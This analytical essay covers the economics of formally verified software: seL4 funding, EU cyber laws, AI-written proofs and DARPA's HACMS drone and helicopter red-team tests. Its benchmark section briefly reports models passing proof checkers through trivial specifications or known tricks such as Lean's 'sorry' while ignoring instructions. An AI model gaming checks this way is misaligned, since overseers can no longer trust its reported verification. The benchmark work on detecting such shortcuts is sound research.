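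Both cases need a private company that was ready to spend the money. Honeywell's and Digital's experience suggests that few such companies existed in the 1980s, and Moretti and colleagues found that public spending increased private spending on average across industries. Public money is therefore more likely to have stood in for missing buyers of verified software than to have driven buyers away. The shortage of experts could still matter if private demand grew quickly, because agencies and companies would then compete for the same people.

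### CSIRO's decision and the case for permanent funding

When a public funder withdraws, it becomes clear whether anyone else will take its place. In May 2021 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, decided to stop funding Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed seL4 and that CSIRO had taken over from NICTA. CSIRO was shifting its computing research towards artificial intelligence, and it considered seL4 a mature technology that outside organisations could support.

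Gernot Heiser, who had led the group for many years, replied that the kernel might be mature but the research was far from finished. One unsolved problem was how to prove that programs cannot leak secrets through the timing of their actions. Verifying whole systems built on the kernel also needed much more work. The group moved to the University of New South Wales, where Heiser is a professor.

CSIRO and Heiser were partly talking about different kinds of work. Companies that already use seL4 have a reason to pay for its maintenance, and seL4 had outside backers by then. But these companies have much less reason to pay for research that competitors can copy. CSIRO's argument that others could take over was therefore more convincing for the existing kernel than for the next generation of proofs. The group's new home was itself a public university.

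Research of this kind is close to what economists call a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude people who do not pay. Governments fund weather forecasting on similar grounds, and few people would call it a failure just because households do not buy their own forecasts. If verified software is a public good, the lack of a market for it is a reason for the state to keep funding it.

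In the router example, suppose most of the extra $60 for a secure router is the manufacturer's share of the cost of a proof about a component any manufacturer could use. An agency could pay for the proof once and give the component away. Secure routers would then cost only a little more than insecure ones, and manufacturers might adopt the component even if their customers never asked about security. A million such routers would spare strangers $40 million of harm. For comparison, the original seL4 kernel and its correctness proof cost a little over $3 million, at the seL4 team's figure of $362 a line.

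The harm figures in this example are invented, but a programme could do a great deal of good in this way without creating any commercial demand for proof. The argument applies best to components that many products share, such as kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. It is much weaker for a proof about one company's insulin pump, because that company can include the cost of the proof in the pump's price.

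One difficulty with permanent funding is that an agency without paying customers can't use prices to judge which software is worth verifying. The Orange Book's designers believed that mandatory secrecy labels were the right answer for secure computers, and Lipner now counts the work on them among computer security's dead ends. An agency could guard against such mistakes by checking whether anyone uses its free components and whether they prevent attacks.

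Public funding can also end for reasons unrelated to the value of the work, as when CSIRO turned towards artificial intelligence. A manufacturer that builds a product around a free verified kernel may need someone to update the proofs for ten or twenty years, and a research agency can rarely promise money for that long.

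## The view that attacks, regulation and cheaper proofs create the buyers

A third view is that companies will buy verified software when something outside the programmes makes it worthwhile, such as a wave of attacks, a law that makes insecure products expensive to sell, or a steep fall in the cost of proofs. On this view, public programmes matter mainly because proof tools take decades to mature and must be ready when the buyers arrive.

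If this view is right, buyers should appear soon after an attack, a legal deadline or a drop in the price of proofs, including in industries that neither DARPA nor ARIA worked with. All three changes were under way in 2026.

### Attacks, and what the victims paid for

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Mozilla said the same month that one release of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by the model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that standard defences no longer suffice against AI that finds and exploits bugs so easily, and that developers need ways to prove their code has none. Galois' *You Can’t Patch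 Your Way Out of This* makes a similar case. Both companies have an interest in the argument, since Anthropic sells models that write proofs and Galois sells verification.

But OpenBSD and Mozilla responded with patches. Much of the new money also went towards finding and patching flaws. For example, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to organisations that would use its model to look for flaws in important software.

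The PHP emergency of October 2026 followed the same course. An estimated 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in it, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Site owners needed a fix quickly, and nobody would have finished a proof about an interpreter as large as PHP's in time.

Better scanning could even reduce the demand for proof. Suppose a program has 300 flaws and an AI scan finds each with probability 0.9. If the developers scan once and patch what they find, about 30 flaws remain, and an attacker with the same tool would find about 27 of those. After three rounds of scanning and patching, the expected number left is 300 × 0.1³, or 0.3. A company might then reasonably decide it didn't need a proof.

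The calculation treats each scan as an independent try, but a model that misses a flaw once will probably miss it again. The OpenBSD flaw survived 27 years of expert review before a new kind of review found it, which suggests that misses are far from independent. Each new release of the program also brings new flaws. When a better model comes out, attackers can use it to find flaws that earlier scans missed, so the case for proof is strongest for code that must withstand attackers with next year's models.

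At least one victim of an attack later paid for proofs. In 2021 Charles Cooper, who leads the blockchain programming language Vyper, accidentally introduced a flaw into its compiler. Attackers exploited the flaw in July 2023 to take more than $60 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Curve and other projects. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, then offered to help prove the compiler correct. The work grew into a company, Sequent, and Curve became its first paying customer. Sequent has proved an upper limit on what any user could extract from depositors in one type of Curve pool through any sequence of actions.

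Curve is an unusual buyer. Its code is public and directly controls other people's money, so an attacker who finds a flaw can empty a pool in minutes, and a patch will not bring the money back. Its depositors bear the loss and know its size, unlike the owner of a hijacked home router. Cooper expects banks and governments to follow, because they have relied on keeping old code private and AI is eroding that protection. If he is right, attacks will create buyers well beyond cryptocurrency, but Curve's purchase is weak evidence that he is.

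### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

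The main requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must assess a product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and keep a list of its software components. It must also test the product regularly and provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

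These rules mostly reward ordinary good practice. They require manufacturers to test and review their products, but do not require formal proof. The ban on shipping known vulnerabilities gives manufacturers no extra credit for ruling out unknown ones. Most manufacturers can also assess their own products. Makers of operating systems, browsers and routers may do so if they follow an approved European standard, while makers of firewalls and hypervisors need an outside assessor. A hypervisor is a virtual machine monitor, like the product Digital cancelled, and seL4 can serve as one. A hypervisor manufacturer might therefore find a proof useful if the assessor accepted it in place of other evidence.

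The Act also leaves out many of the products that Fisher and colleagues had in mind. It exempts products made solely for defence. It also excludes medical devices, cars and aircraft, which have their own safety rules, so it gives pacemaker manufacturers, for example, no new reason to verify their software.

The Act may nevertheless raise demand for proof indirectly. As AI scanners improve and expose more vulnerabilities, it gets harder to ship old code lawfully without fixing it. Manufacturers must also supply updates for free, so a proof that prevents flaws saves them the cost of fixing those flaws later.

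A second EU law addresses the lack of liability that Fisher and colleagues noted. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People can claim compensation from its maker if a defect, including a security flaw, injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. A manufacturer may avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence could weaken as verification becomes routine. But only individuals can claim, so if hijacked routers knock a company's website offline, the company cannot claim compensation from the routers' maker under this law.

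### How an untrusted AI can produce a trustworthy proof

Cheaper proofs are the change that supporters of both programmes have wanted longest. Finding a proof can take months of trial and error, but a small program can check a finished one by confirming that each step obeys a fixed set of logical rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs one of the best uses for language models, because the checker will reject any nonsense a model writes and make it try again. He also expects AI to increase demand for proof, because people will not want to review all the code that AI writes.

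*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models can write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given specification, which the paper calls "vericoding". The researchers assembled 12,504 formal specifications and ran their experiments on the 10,868 that passed quality checks. One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers, each written as a list of zeros and ones. The specification requires that the result contain only zeros and ones and that its value equal the sum of the two inputs.

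The model receives a file with the specification filled in and gaps where the program and proof should go. A script puts the model's answers into the gaps and looks for known tricks, such as a Lean command called "sorry" that accepts a claim without proof. It then runs the checker and sends any error messages back to the model. On most tasks, models had five attempts.

They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (which works with the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the work to automatic solvers, while Lean needs the steps spelled out. Lean's advantage is that a small program, its kernel, checks every step, whereas users of Dafny and Verus have to trust a much larger solver.

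The checker does not test whether the specification is the right one. If the binary-addition task had left out the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, since an empty list contains nothing other than zeros and ones. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their own collection with trivial solutions of this kind. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a later benchmark of classical algorithms, found that models produced programs that passed the checker but did not follow other instructions, such as which algorithm to use.

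### From exercises to whole programs

Those success rates are now out of date. Progress was already fast in 2025 on the easier task of completing the proof for an existing Dafny program, where Bursuc and colleagues reported that the success rate rose from 68% to 96% within a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) clarifies that the 96% counts all tasks solved by at least one of several models, and that the best single model reached about 89%.

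Models still did poorly on harder tests in the spring of 2026. *VeriContest* (2026) used problems from programming competitions. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for 97% of the problems, but no model completed the proof for more than about 15% of them, or the full chain of specification, program and proof for more than about 6%. These figures come from single tries. Teams of AI agents that could keep trying did far better that autumn.

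In October 2026 Anthropic and a start-up called Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude, Anthropic's model, converted each test into a specification that the program must not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes, then proved that the program met it. This avoided much of the work of writing specifications, because the tests already contained the requirements. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed.

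These proofs do not rule out wrong answers, which a library can give without ever crashing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs hold for particular entry points on a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor, a type less common than those in most phones and servers. OpenNET adds that they do not cover problems caused by programs running in parallel, code loaded while the program runs or faulty hardware.

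Google DeepMind proved much stronger properties of a single product. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues verified security guarantees of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. They showed, for instance, that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read older messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the proofs cover a small test program that uses Signal's code for one-to-one messaging, and not the rest of Signal's library.

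*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program for x86, the type of processor most PCs use. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 produced the proof with frontier models and expert guidance, but without the resources of an AI laboratory.

### What a verified line might cost

The first seL4 kernel cost $362 a line. The equivalent for AI can be estimated from the size of the proofs in the Anthropic project. Let L be the number of lines of proof, t the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each line, r the number of tokens the AI generates for each one that ends up in the proof, p the price of a token and S the number of lines of source code. The cost per line of source code is then

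cost per line = (L × t × r × p) / S

OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program with 18,000 machine instructions. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the price of Claude Fable 5.1 at $50 per million output tokens. The other values are guesses: 15 tokens per line of proof, nine tokens discarded by the agents for every one they keep, and six machine instructions per line of source code. With these values, the proof would take 90 million tokens and cost $4,500, or $1.50 for each of the program's 3,000 lines of source code. If the agents discarded 99 of every 100 tokens, it would cost $15 a line.

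This leaves out the model's input tokens, the computers that run the checker and all human work. It also compares proofs of different strength, since the seL4 proof established that the kernel does everything its specification prescribes, while most of Anthropic's proofs only rule out crashes. Tobias Philipp's experiment gives a separate estimate, mainly of the human work. He wrote no code himself but supervised a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of verified security software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. The table applies that ratio to seL4.

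| Basis of the estimate | Cost per line |
|---|---|
| First seL4 kernel | $362 |
| Second kernel, as the seL4 team estimated | $127 |
| First seL4 kernel, with Philipp's savings | $9–18 |
| AI tokens only, for a proof that rules out crashes | $1.50–15 |

Some attempts still fail. A write-up from the programming-language project Fiducia describes a four-day effort in which Claude used about $3,000 of computing, went through more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, and left five steps unproved. A buyer has to budget for such failures, but even several would cost little compared with a team of specialists.

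The Cyber Resilience Act has more effect at these prices. Suppose a 10,000-line component would need five security patches during its support period, each costing $50,000 to write, test and distribute. A proof that prevented all five would save the manufacturer $250,000. At $362 a line the proof would cost $3.6 million, far more than it saved. At $18 a line it would cost $180,000, which is less than the patches. But a manufacturer with no duty to supply patches might never have spent the $250,000, so the proof would save it nothing. In some cases, then, it may take both cheap proofs and regulation to create a buyer.

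Deciding what to prove remains expensive. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. In Philipp's project, several critical defects escaped the proofs. After trying to verify its own work with Claude, the blockchain company Succinct recommended in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that people write the trusted parts by hand and leave only the proofs to AI. At 100 lines an hour, reviewing the 26,000 trusted lines behind DeepMind's Signal proofs would take 260 hours, or more than six working weeks. Part of that effort would carry over to other products, because the definition of the processor stays the same.

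### Investors' money and customers' money

Private investors put large sums into verification companies in 2026. One company, &Truth, announced $70 million of seed funding in October. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* reports that the company has named no investors and has no product, price or customer yet. &Truth says AI makes proof work 100 times faster and that its own automation makes it another 100 times faster. Together, these gains would cut seL4's cost from $362 a line to less than four cents.

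Investors do not need to believe that customers are likely. If $70 million bought a stake that would be worth $2 billion if the company succeeded, a 3.5% chance of success would be enough to break even on average. Some investors may also care about more than the return. &Truth describes its backers as leaders in AI safety and venture capital, and it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose. The firm of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent funder of AI safety, was one of the two lead investors in Sequent's $2.2 million round. Such investors might support verification because they think the world needs it, so their investments are a poor guide to what banks or carmakers will pay.

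Sequent raised about a thirtieth as much as &Truth and has a paying customer. VentureBeat reports that Theorem, which raised $6 million, already has customers in AI research labs and electronic design, but identifies them only by sector. SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) describes a related business, which checks an AI's answers to questions about tax, medicine or finance against formal rules. Pramaana could do very well even if nobody bought a verified program.

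Some companies pay for proofs through their own engineers' wages. Category Labs, a blockchain developer, spent four person-weeks in 2025 proving by hand that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. It now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of that work. Like Curve, it works in an industry where a bug can directly cost someone money. Donors fund some of the work that might look like private demand. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* mentions plans to join Signal Shot, a project to verify the Signal messaging software. The Beneficial AI Foundation, a charity, is funding that project.

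Anthropic and Google DeepMind also spent their own money, but they did so to demonstrate what their models could do, not as customers for verified libraries or a verified messaging app. Because they own the models, they can profit from any sales that follow. Their spending weakens the argument that a government must pay for public demonstrations because no company will.

Cheaper proofs may also bring verification companies less business than their investors hope. Tolmach and Klaus describe an Anthropic engineer who asked a model to express some of the company's code in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. A company that works like this buys a general-purpose AI subscription and uses proof tools to find bugs. It may never commission a full proof or pay more for a verified component.

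### The public money behind private proofs

Several of these companies depend on work governments paid for long before 2026. Sequent's AI searches for proofs, and HOL4, a program that uses no AI, checks them. HOL4 grew out of academic research at the University of Cambridge. Kumar earlier helped create CakeML, a compiler verified down to the instructions the processor runs. One of his co-creators worked at NICTA, where seL4 began.

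Anthropic's 180 million lines of proof are in Rocq, a proof assistant from France's state-funded INRIA. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of &Truth, leads work on the solver cvc5, which has received grants from DARPA and the US National Science Foundation. Lean is an exception. It began at Microsoft, and a nonprofit supported by philanthropists now develops it.

Public agencies are still paying for some proofs that private users could have commissioned. In August 2026 Proofcraft, a company that maintains seL4's proofs, completed the kernel's security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, which are in most smartphones (Proofcraft, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre funded the work. If attacks and regulation had already created strong demand, one might expect manufacturers of Arm devices to have paid for the proofs themselves, though they may have been content to let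 a government do it.

This history makes it hard to separate the third view from the view that public programmes create buyers. The 2023 attack gave Curve a reason to buy, AI made the proof affordable, and academic research supplied the checker. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that AI is already capable enough and that the readiness of the tools now limits verification. That would make agencies' earlier spending on tools more valuable, even if it created no demand at the time.

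No single programme necessarily deserves the credit. Sequent could probably have built its product on Lean or Rocq if HOL4 had never existed, and losing one grant or one agency would have made little difference to Curve. But without any public research on proof assistants since the 1980s, Sequent would have had far fewer tools to choose from and people to hire.

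## What HACMS built and what its attack tests showed

Besides the papers and research code that most work on proof tools produces, HACMS produced vehicles that hired attackers tried to take over. They attacked the original software first, then tried again after each round of rebuilding. These tests are the programme's main evidence that verified software can withstand determined attackers.

The programme covered four vehicles, which DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2015) lists as an open-source quadcopter, a helicopter, an unmanned ground vehicle and an American-built car. Tests of the original software found significant vulnerabilities in all four, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2014). The aircraft are the best documented. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the aircraft team, which included Boeing, Galois, NICTA and the University of Minnesota. *A Formal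 Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes what the team built.

### The aircraft and the attacks they had to survive

The quadcopter was a commercial hobby model that the team rebuilt and named the SMACCMcopter. The helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, is 32 feet long and weighs 4,700 pounds. It can fly itself, but on test flights it carries a safety pilot who can override the autonomous controls.

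From the programme's second phase, both aircraft had the same basic layout. A flight control computer kept the aircraft stable, and a separate mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran extras such as the camera. An attacker on the radio link would therefore reach the mission computer first.

Before designing anything, the engineers decided what the software should protect against. They assumed that an authorised operator may give any order, even one that destroys the aircraft, because a military user might have a reason to. They also assumed that an enemy can always jam the radio. They then worked through public catalogues of known attacks and software weaknesses and turned them into requirements. For example, the aircraft must act only on well-formed commands from its ground station, and it must switch to a behaviour chosen in advance if the radio link fails.

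### From a checked model to a working aircraft

The team described each aircraft's software in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a notation for the parts of a system and the connections between them. An AADL model specifies which programs run on which processor, what data each program sends and where it goes. It does not include the programs' code.

A tool called AGREE then checked how the parts would behave together. Engineers gave each component a contract, which consists of an assumption about what the component receives and a guarantee about what it does in return. Let A and G be the assumption and guarantee of the whole system, and let Aᵢ and Gᵢ be those of component i. Leaving aside how contracts refer to earlier moments in time, AGREE has to prove two statements:

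A ∧ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ⇒ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ

A ∧ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ⇒ G

The components must give one another the inputs they need, and together they must meet the guarantees set for the whole system. If AGREE cannot prove this, it produces a scenario in which a guarantee fails. The team used it on the protocol that lets several ground stations share the helicopter. One station might be authorised to set the route and another only to point the camera, and the helicopter must ignore any order that exceeds the sender's authority.

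This method lets engineers check a large system without analysing all its code at once, but the conclusion holds only if each program meets its contract. Engineers had to establish that in some other way, and Cofer and colleagues mention coverage-based testing as one option. A system-level proof could therefore rest partly on the kind of testing that misses the division by zero in the seL4 team's example.

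A second tool, Resolute, built assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is secure, with evidence for every step. For example, to support the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from its ground station, Resolute requires evidence that the encryption algorithm is correct. It then traces the routes in the AADL model by which a command can reach execution and checks that they all pass through decryption. When engineers change the model, Resolute rebuilds the argument.

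Galois created a programming language, Ivory, for writing the components themselves. Ivory is memory-safe, meaning its programs cannot read or write outside the memory set aside for them. It does this by forbidding risky features of C, the usual language for such devices. For example, arrays have a fixed length, and programmers cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses. The Ivory compiler produces C code that follows these rules. This removes a large class of flaws that attackers exploit, but it does not guarantee that an autopilot will steer correctly.

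seL4 kept the components on the mission computer apart, so the team could leave ordinary software, such as Linux and the camera program, unverified and confine it to its own partition. By this time seL4's proof extended to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

Finally, a tool called Trusted Build generated the complete system from the AADL model and the components, including the settings that determine which programs seL4 allows to communicate. Engineers therefore did not have to copy the design into code by hand and risk adding a connection that nobody had analysed. The team verified only the code that passes messages between programs on seL4, so most of Trusted Build had no proof and belonged to the trusted computing base.

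### What happens to a hostile message

The mission computer on the SMACCMcopter, a quadcopter, checks whether each radio command comes from the real ground station and has the right form. Fisher and colleagues report a proof that the SMACCMcopter drops every message that fails either check, so an attacker without the right credentials cannot get a command accepted.

The checking code is a target because it must read a hostile message before rejecting it. In many systems, a message longer than the programmer expected can overwrite nearby memory and give the sender control, but Ivory's rules prevent this.

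*Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) describes a demonstration of attacks through a quadcopter's camera software. On an unprotected quadcopter, the attackers got into the camera's Linux system over Wi-Fi and from there reached the drone's encryption keys. They replaced the keys with their own and took over the aircraft. On the hardened version, they could still disrupt the camera, but seL4 gave the camera's partition no access to the keys or the flight controls.

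Isolating the camera software is not enough to protect the helicopter, because that software also helps guide the flight. The camera can lock on to a point on the ground and guide the aircraft in circles around it, so attackers who control its software can send false guidance through a permitted channel. In the third phase the team therefore added a geofence, a small monitor that overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave a defined area. Fisher and colleagues write that the team proved the monitor correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. The monitor limits where false guidance can take the aircraft, but it does not detect that the guidance is false.

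An order sent with stolen credentials would pass the checks on the radio link, and Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward remedy. Jamming also remained possible, although the quadcopter could detect a flood of messages and respond in a way that suited its mission. The team proved that the motor controller would eventually act on any valid order that reached the quadcopter, but could not guarantee that an order would reach it.

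### Six weeks with the source code

The red team consisted of professional penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. They had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and compiled programs, so the system could not rely on secrecy to keep them out. Few real attackers know a system this well.

| Test | Aircraft | Where the attack began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
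| Original software | Quadcopter | Radio link | Attackers took control in flight |
| Original software | Helicopter | Mission computer's software | Attackers broke in within an hour |
| End of phase 1 | Quadcopter | Radio link | No break-in in six weeks |
| End of phase 2 | Both | Radio link, then inside the Linux partition | No break-in and no escape in six weeks |
| Final flights | Quadcopter | Wireless link | Aircraft completed its mission |
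| Final flights | Helicopter | Infected USB device, then tampered camera software | Both attacks failed |
| DEF CON, 2021 | Quadcopter | Open challenge to hackers | No successful attack |

The original quadcopter's radio link had no encryption, and the attackers could shut out the operator and fly the drone themselves. This did not surprise Fisher and colleagues, since the manufacturer had probably worried more about customers losing control of their drones than about attackers taking over. The attackers also broke into the helicopter, a more serious product that, DARPA writes, Boeing's engineers had been confident nobody could hack. The attackers got in through configuration and memory problems in third-party components, then reached the flight control computer.

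Sixteen months into the programme, the red team received the rebuilt quadcopter. They had six weeks to disrupt it wirelessly and failed. A penetration-testing expert at DARPA said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

The second phase included a harder test. After failing to break in remotely, the attackers received full administrator rights in the Linux partition, as if they had already taken over the camera software. Six weeks later, they had not escaped from the partition or disrupted anything outside it on either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter's Linux partition during a flight and destroyed the vision software, but the aircraft flew on normally. The helicopter's flight tests also took place in this phase, 18 months ahead of schedule.

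The final flights tested the helicopter against attacks by a disloyal maintenance worker and a compromised supplier. In one test, an infected device plugged into the helicopter's USB port attacked the software that records flight data. On the old design, the infection could spread to the camera controls and disable the camera, which would force the crew to abandon the mission. On the new design, it stayed in the data recorder's partition. In the other test, malicious code already inside the camera software failed to reroute the helicopter into forbidden airspace.

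In its final report, the red team judged that the aircraft could withstand most kinds of attack, and that this was rare even among hardened systems already in use. It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components it examined in the last phase.

On 6 August 2021, DARPA invited attendees at the hacker conference DEF CON to attack the quadcopter. Gernot Heiser (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel had comprehensively withstood their attacks, and DARPA also reports that the attackers failed. Both had an interest in that result, and neither states how many people tried or for how long. A few days at a conference are also a weaker test than six weeks with the source code. But the event brought in attackers who had not spent years working with the developers.

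### How much of the security came from proof

The red team attacked each aircraft before and after its rebuilding. It broke into the originals with little difficulty but, with the same inside knowledge, found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts. Bad luck or a lack of skill therefore probably doesn't explain its later failures.

However, the rebuilt quadcopter gained encryption, partitions, a safer programming language and a new operating system as well as proofs. A competent team without formal methods could have encrypted the radio link, corrected the configuration mistakes and put the camera software in a partition under an ordinary hypervisor. HACMS did not build such a version for the red team to attack, so the results can't separate the benefit of proof from the benefit of good security engineering.

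The attack from inside the Linux partition comes closest to testing the seL4 proof, because the proof guarantees isolation. An unverified hypervisor might also have held out for six weeks. A proof also covers attacks that nobody thought of in that time, but a six-week test cannot demonstrate this. The red team's comparison with hardened systems already in use, which was a professional judgement rather than a measurement, suggests that the aircraft were more secure than systems built to good conventional practice.

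The red team also helped to improve the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues call its members "friendly adversaries" who reported problems so that the developers could fix them in the next version. The final software had therefore benefited from several rounds of expert attack, which a manufacturer that bought only the tools would not get.

### Where DARPA and the engineers differ

DARPA's account of the helicopter flight is more dramatic than the engineers'. DARPA says that two test pilots were at the controls during an attack from inside a partition, and that the HACMS team was confident enough to risk the pilots' lives. Cofer and colleagues confirm that the helicopter was attacked in flight, but they mention only one safety pilot, who could switch off the autonomous system and fly by hand. The attacks they describe came from the USB device and the camera software. Fisher and colleagues say the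 all-out attack from inside the Linux partition targeted the quadcopter, which carried nobody.

The helicopter can hold two people, so DARPA may be describing a different flight or combining several tests. This makes little difference to the evidence on security, because the flights repeated particular attacks for demonstration, while the attackers could try anything during their six weeks on the ground. The flights are better evidence that the new software was fast enough to fly a real helicopter.

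Accounts also differ on how much of the quadcopter's software the team replaced. DARPA says about 80,000 of 100,000 lines. Cofer and colleagues write that the team produced all of it with the new methods, but they also describe the camera program as an untrusted component running on Linux, so "all" must exclude that program. Fisher and colleagues count about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code at the end of the first phase, before the team added the Linux camera program. The rebuilt quadcopter still lacked about a fifth of the original's satellite navigation between waypoints.

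DARPA also makes broader claims about security. Its later report on military systems says that a proof that software does what it should and nothing else "implies someone cannot hack it". The engineers' paper claims provable security against "many classes" of attack. Its lead author, Darren Cofer, went further at a briefing reported by McKenna, where he spoke of proofs that the systems had no exploitable vulnerabilities. The paper's wording is more accurate, because the proofs did not cover stolen credentials, faulty hardware or the parts of the helicopter that the team left unchanged.

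### What stayed unverified

The team rebuilt the helicopter's software in phases. The mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. In the first phase, the team put seL4 underneath this software without rewriting it. In the second, they rewrote part of it in Ivory and added components to authenticate messages and check each ground station's authority. In the third, they rewrote the flight control computer's input and output code and its outer control loops, which set the course that the faster inner loops follow.

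The flight control computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof, because the hardware required it. The engineers considered this acceptable because the computer had no direct contact with the outside world and sat behind the mission computer, which ran seL4. This reasoning is sound for remote attacks, but the design makes the whole aircraft depend on the mission computer. An attacker who got past that computer, or reached the flight control computer by another route, would face an ordinary operating system.

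The programme assumed that all hardware worked correctly, and its main tests excluded attacks that needed physical access. DARPA focused on remote attacks because an enemy can launch them against many vehicles at once. The USB test included one kind of insider with physical access, but not someone who tampers with the processor or replaces a circuit board.

Bugs in CompCert, the verified compiler that helped persuade DARPA to start HACMS, show how such assumptions can fail. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers, which he had found by feeding them randomly generated programs. A few were in CompCert, in a part that its proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. In six years of processor time, he found no case of the verified part producing wrong code.

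### What the programme cost

Adding up the figures in DARPA's yearly budget documents gives the total spending on HACMS. *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013) gives the spending for fiscal year 2012, and the 2014 and 2015 documents cover the next three years. *Information & Communications Technology*, the budget document of May 2017, covers 2016 and 2017 and shows no funding request for 2018.

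| Fiscal year | HACMS ($m) |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 8.25 |
| 2013 | 16.06 |
| 2014 | 23.89 |
| 2015 (estimate) | 24.00 |
| 2016 | 20.48 |
| 2017 (estimate) | 12.97 |
| Total | 105.65 |

HACMS cost about $106 million, more than 30 times as much as the original seL4 kernel and its correctness proof. The total could be off by several million dollars because $37 million of it is estimated and DARPA's plans changed. In early 2015, for instance, DARPA expected to spend $34.5 million on HACMS in 2016, but it later reported only $20.5 million.

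Computerworld put the Rockwell Collins team's aircraft project at $18 million over four and a half years, or about 17% of the total. The rest of the spending included work on the car and the ground vehicle, other research on tools, and the red team. The total excludes DARPA's later programmes and the Australian money that funded the original seL4 proof. One of those programmes, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, built on HACMS technology, and DARPA requested $17 million for its first year.

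### Price, upkeep and certification

A manufacturer looking at HACMS in 2017 could reasonably conclude that its own engineers would be able to use the methods. The Boeing engineers who rebuilt the helicopter's software, with some support from the researchers, came from the company's defence business as well as its research division. The manufacturer could also conclude that verified software need not slow an aircraft down, but it would have learned much less about the price of such software.

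Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* lists lower development costs among the programme's aims. Dividing the $18 million by the quadcopter's 80,000 new lines does not give a usable price. The result, $225 a line, includes the cost of rebuilding much of a helicopter and of inventing tools that a later customer would not have to pay for again. A manufacturer would need to know how many hours Boeing's engineers worked and how long a conventional upgrade would have taken, but the published accounts give neither figure.

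The quadcopter team finished 80,000 lines in 16 months because most of the code received Ivory's guarantee of memory safety, which takes less work than a full proof of correctness. At seL4's rate of about 13 person-years for 10,000 lines, not counting the general tools, the same amount of code would have taken 104 person-years, or 78 people working full-time for 16 months. For a manufacturer, the lesson was to reuse a kernel that someone else had already proved correct, rewrite the critical code in a safe language and confine everything else to partitions. Modelling and rewriting would then account for more of the cost than proof.

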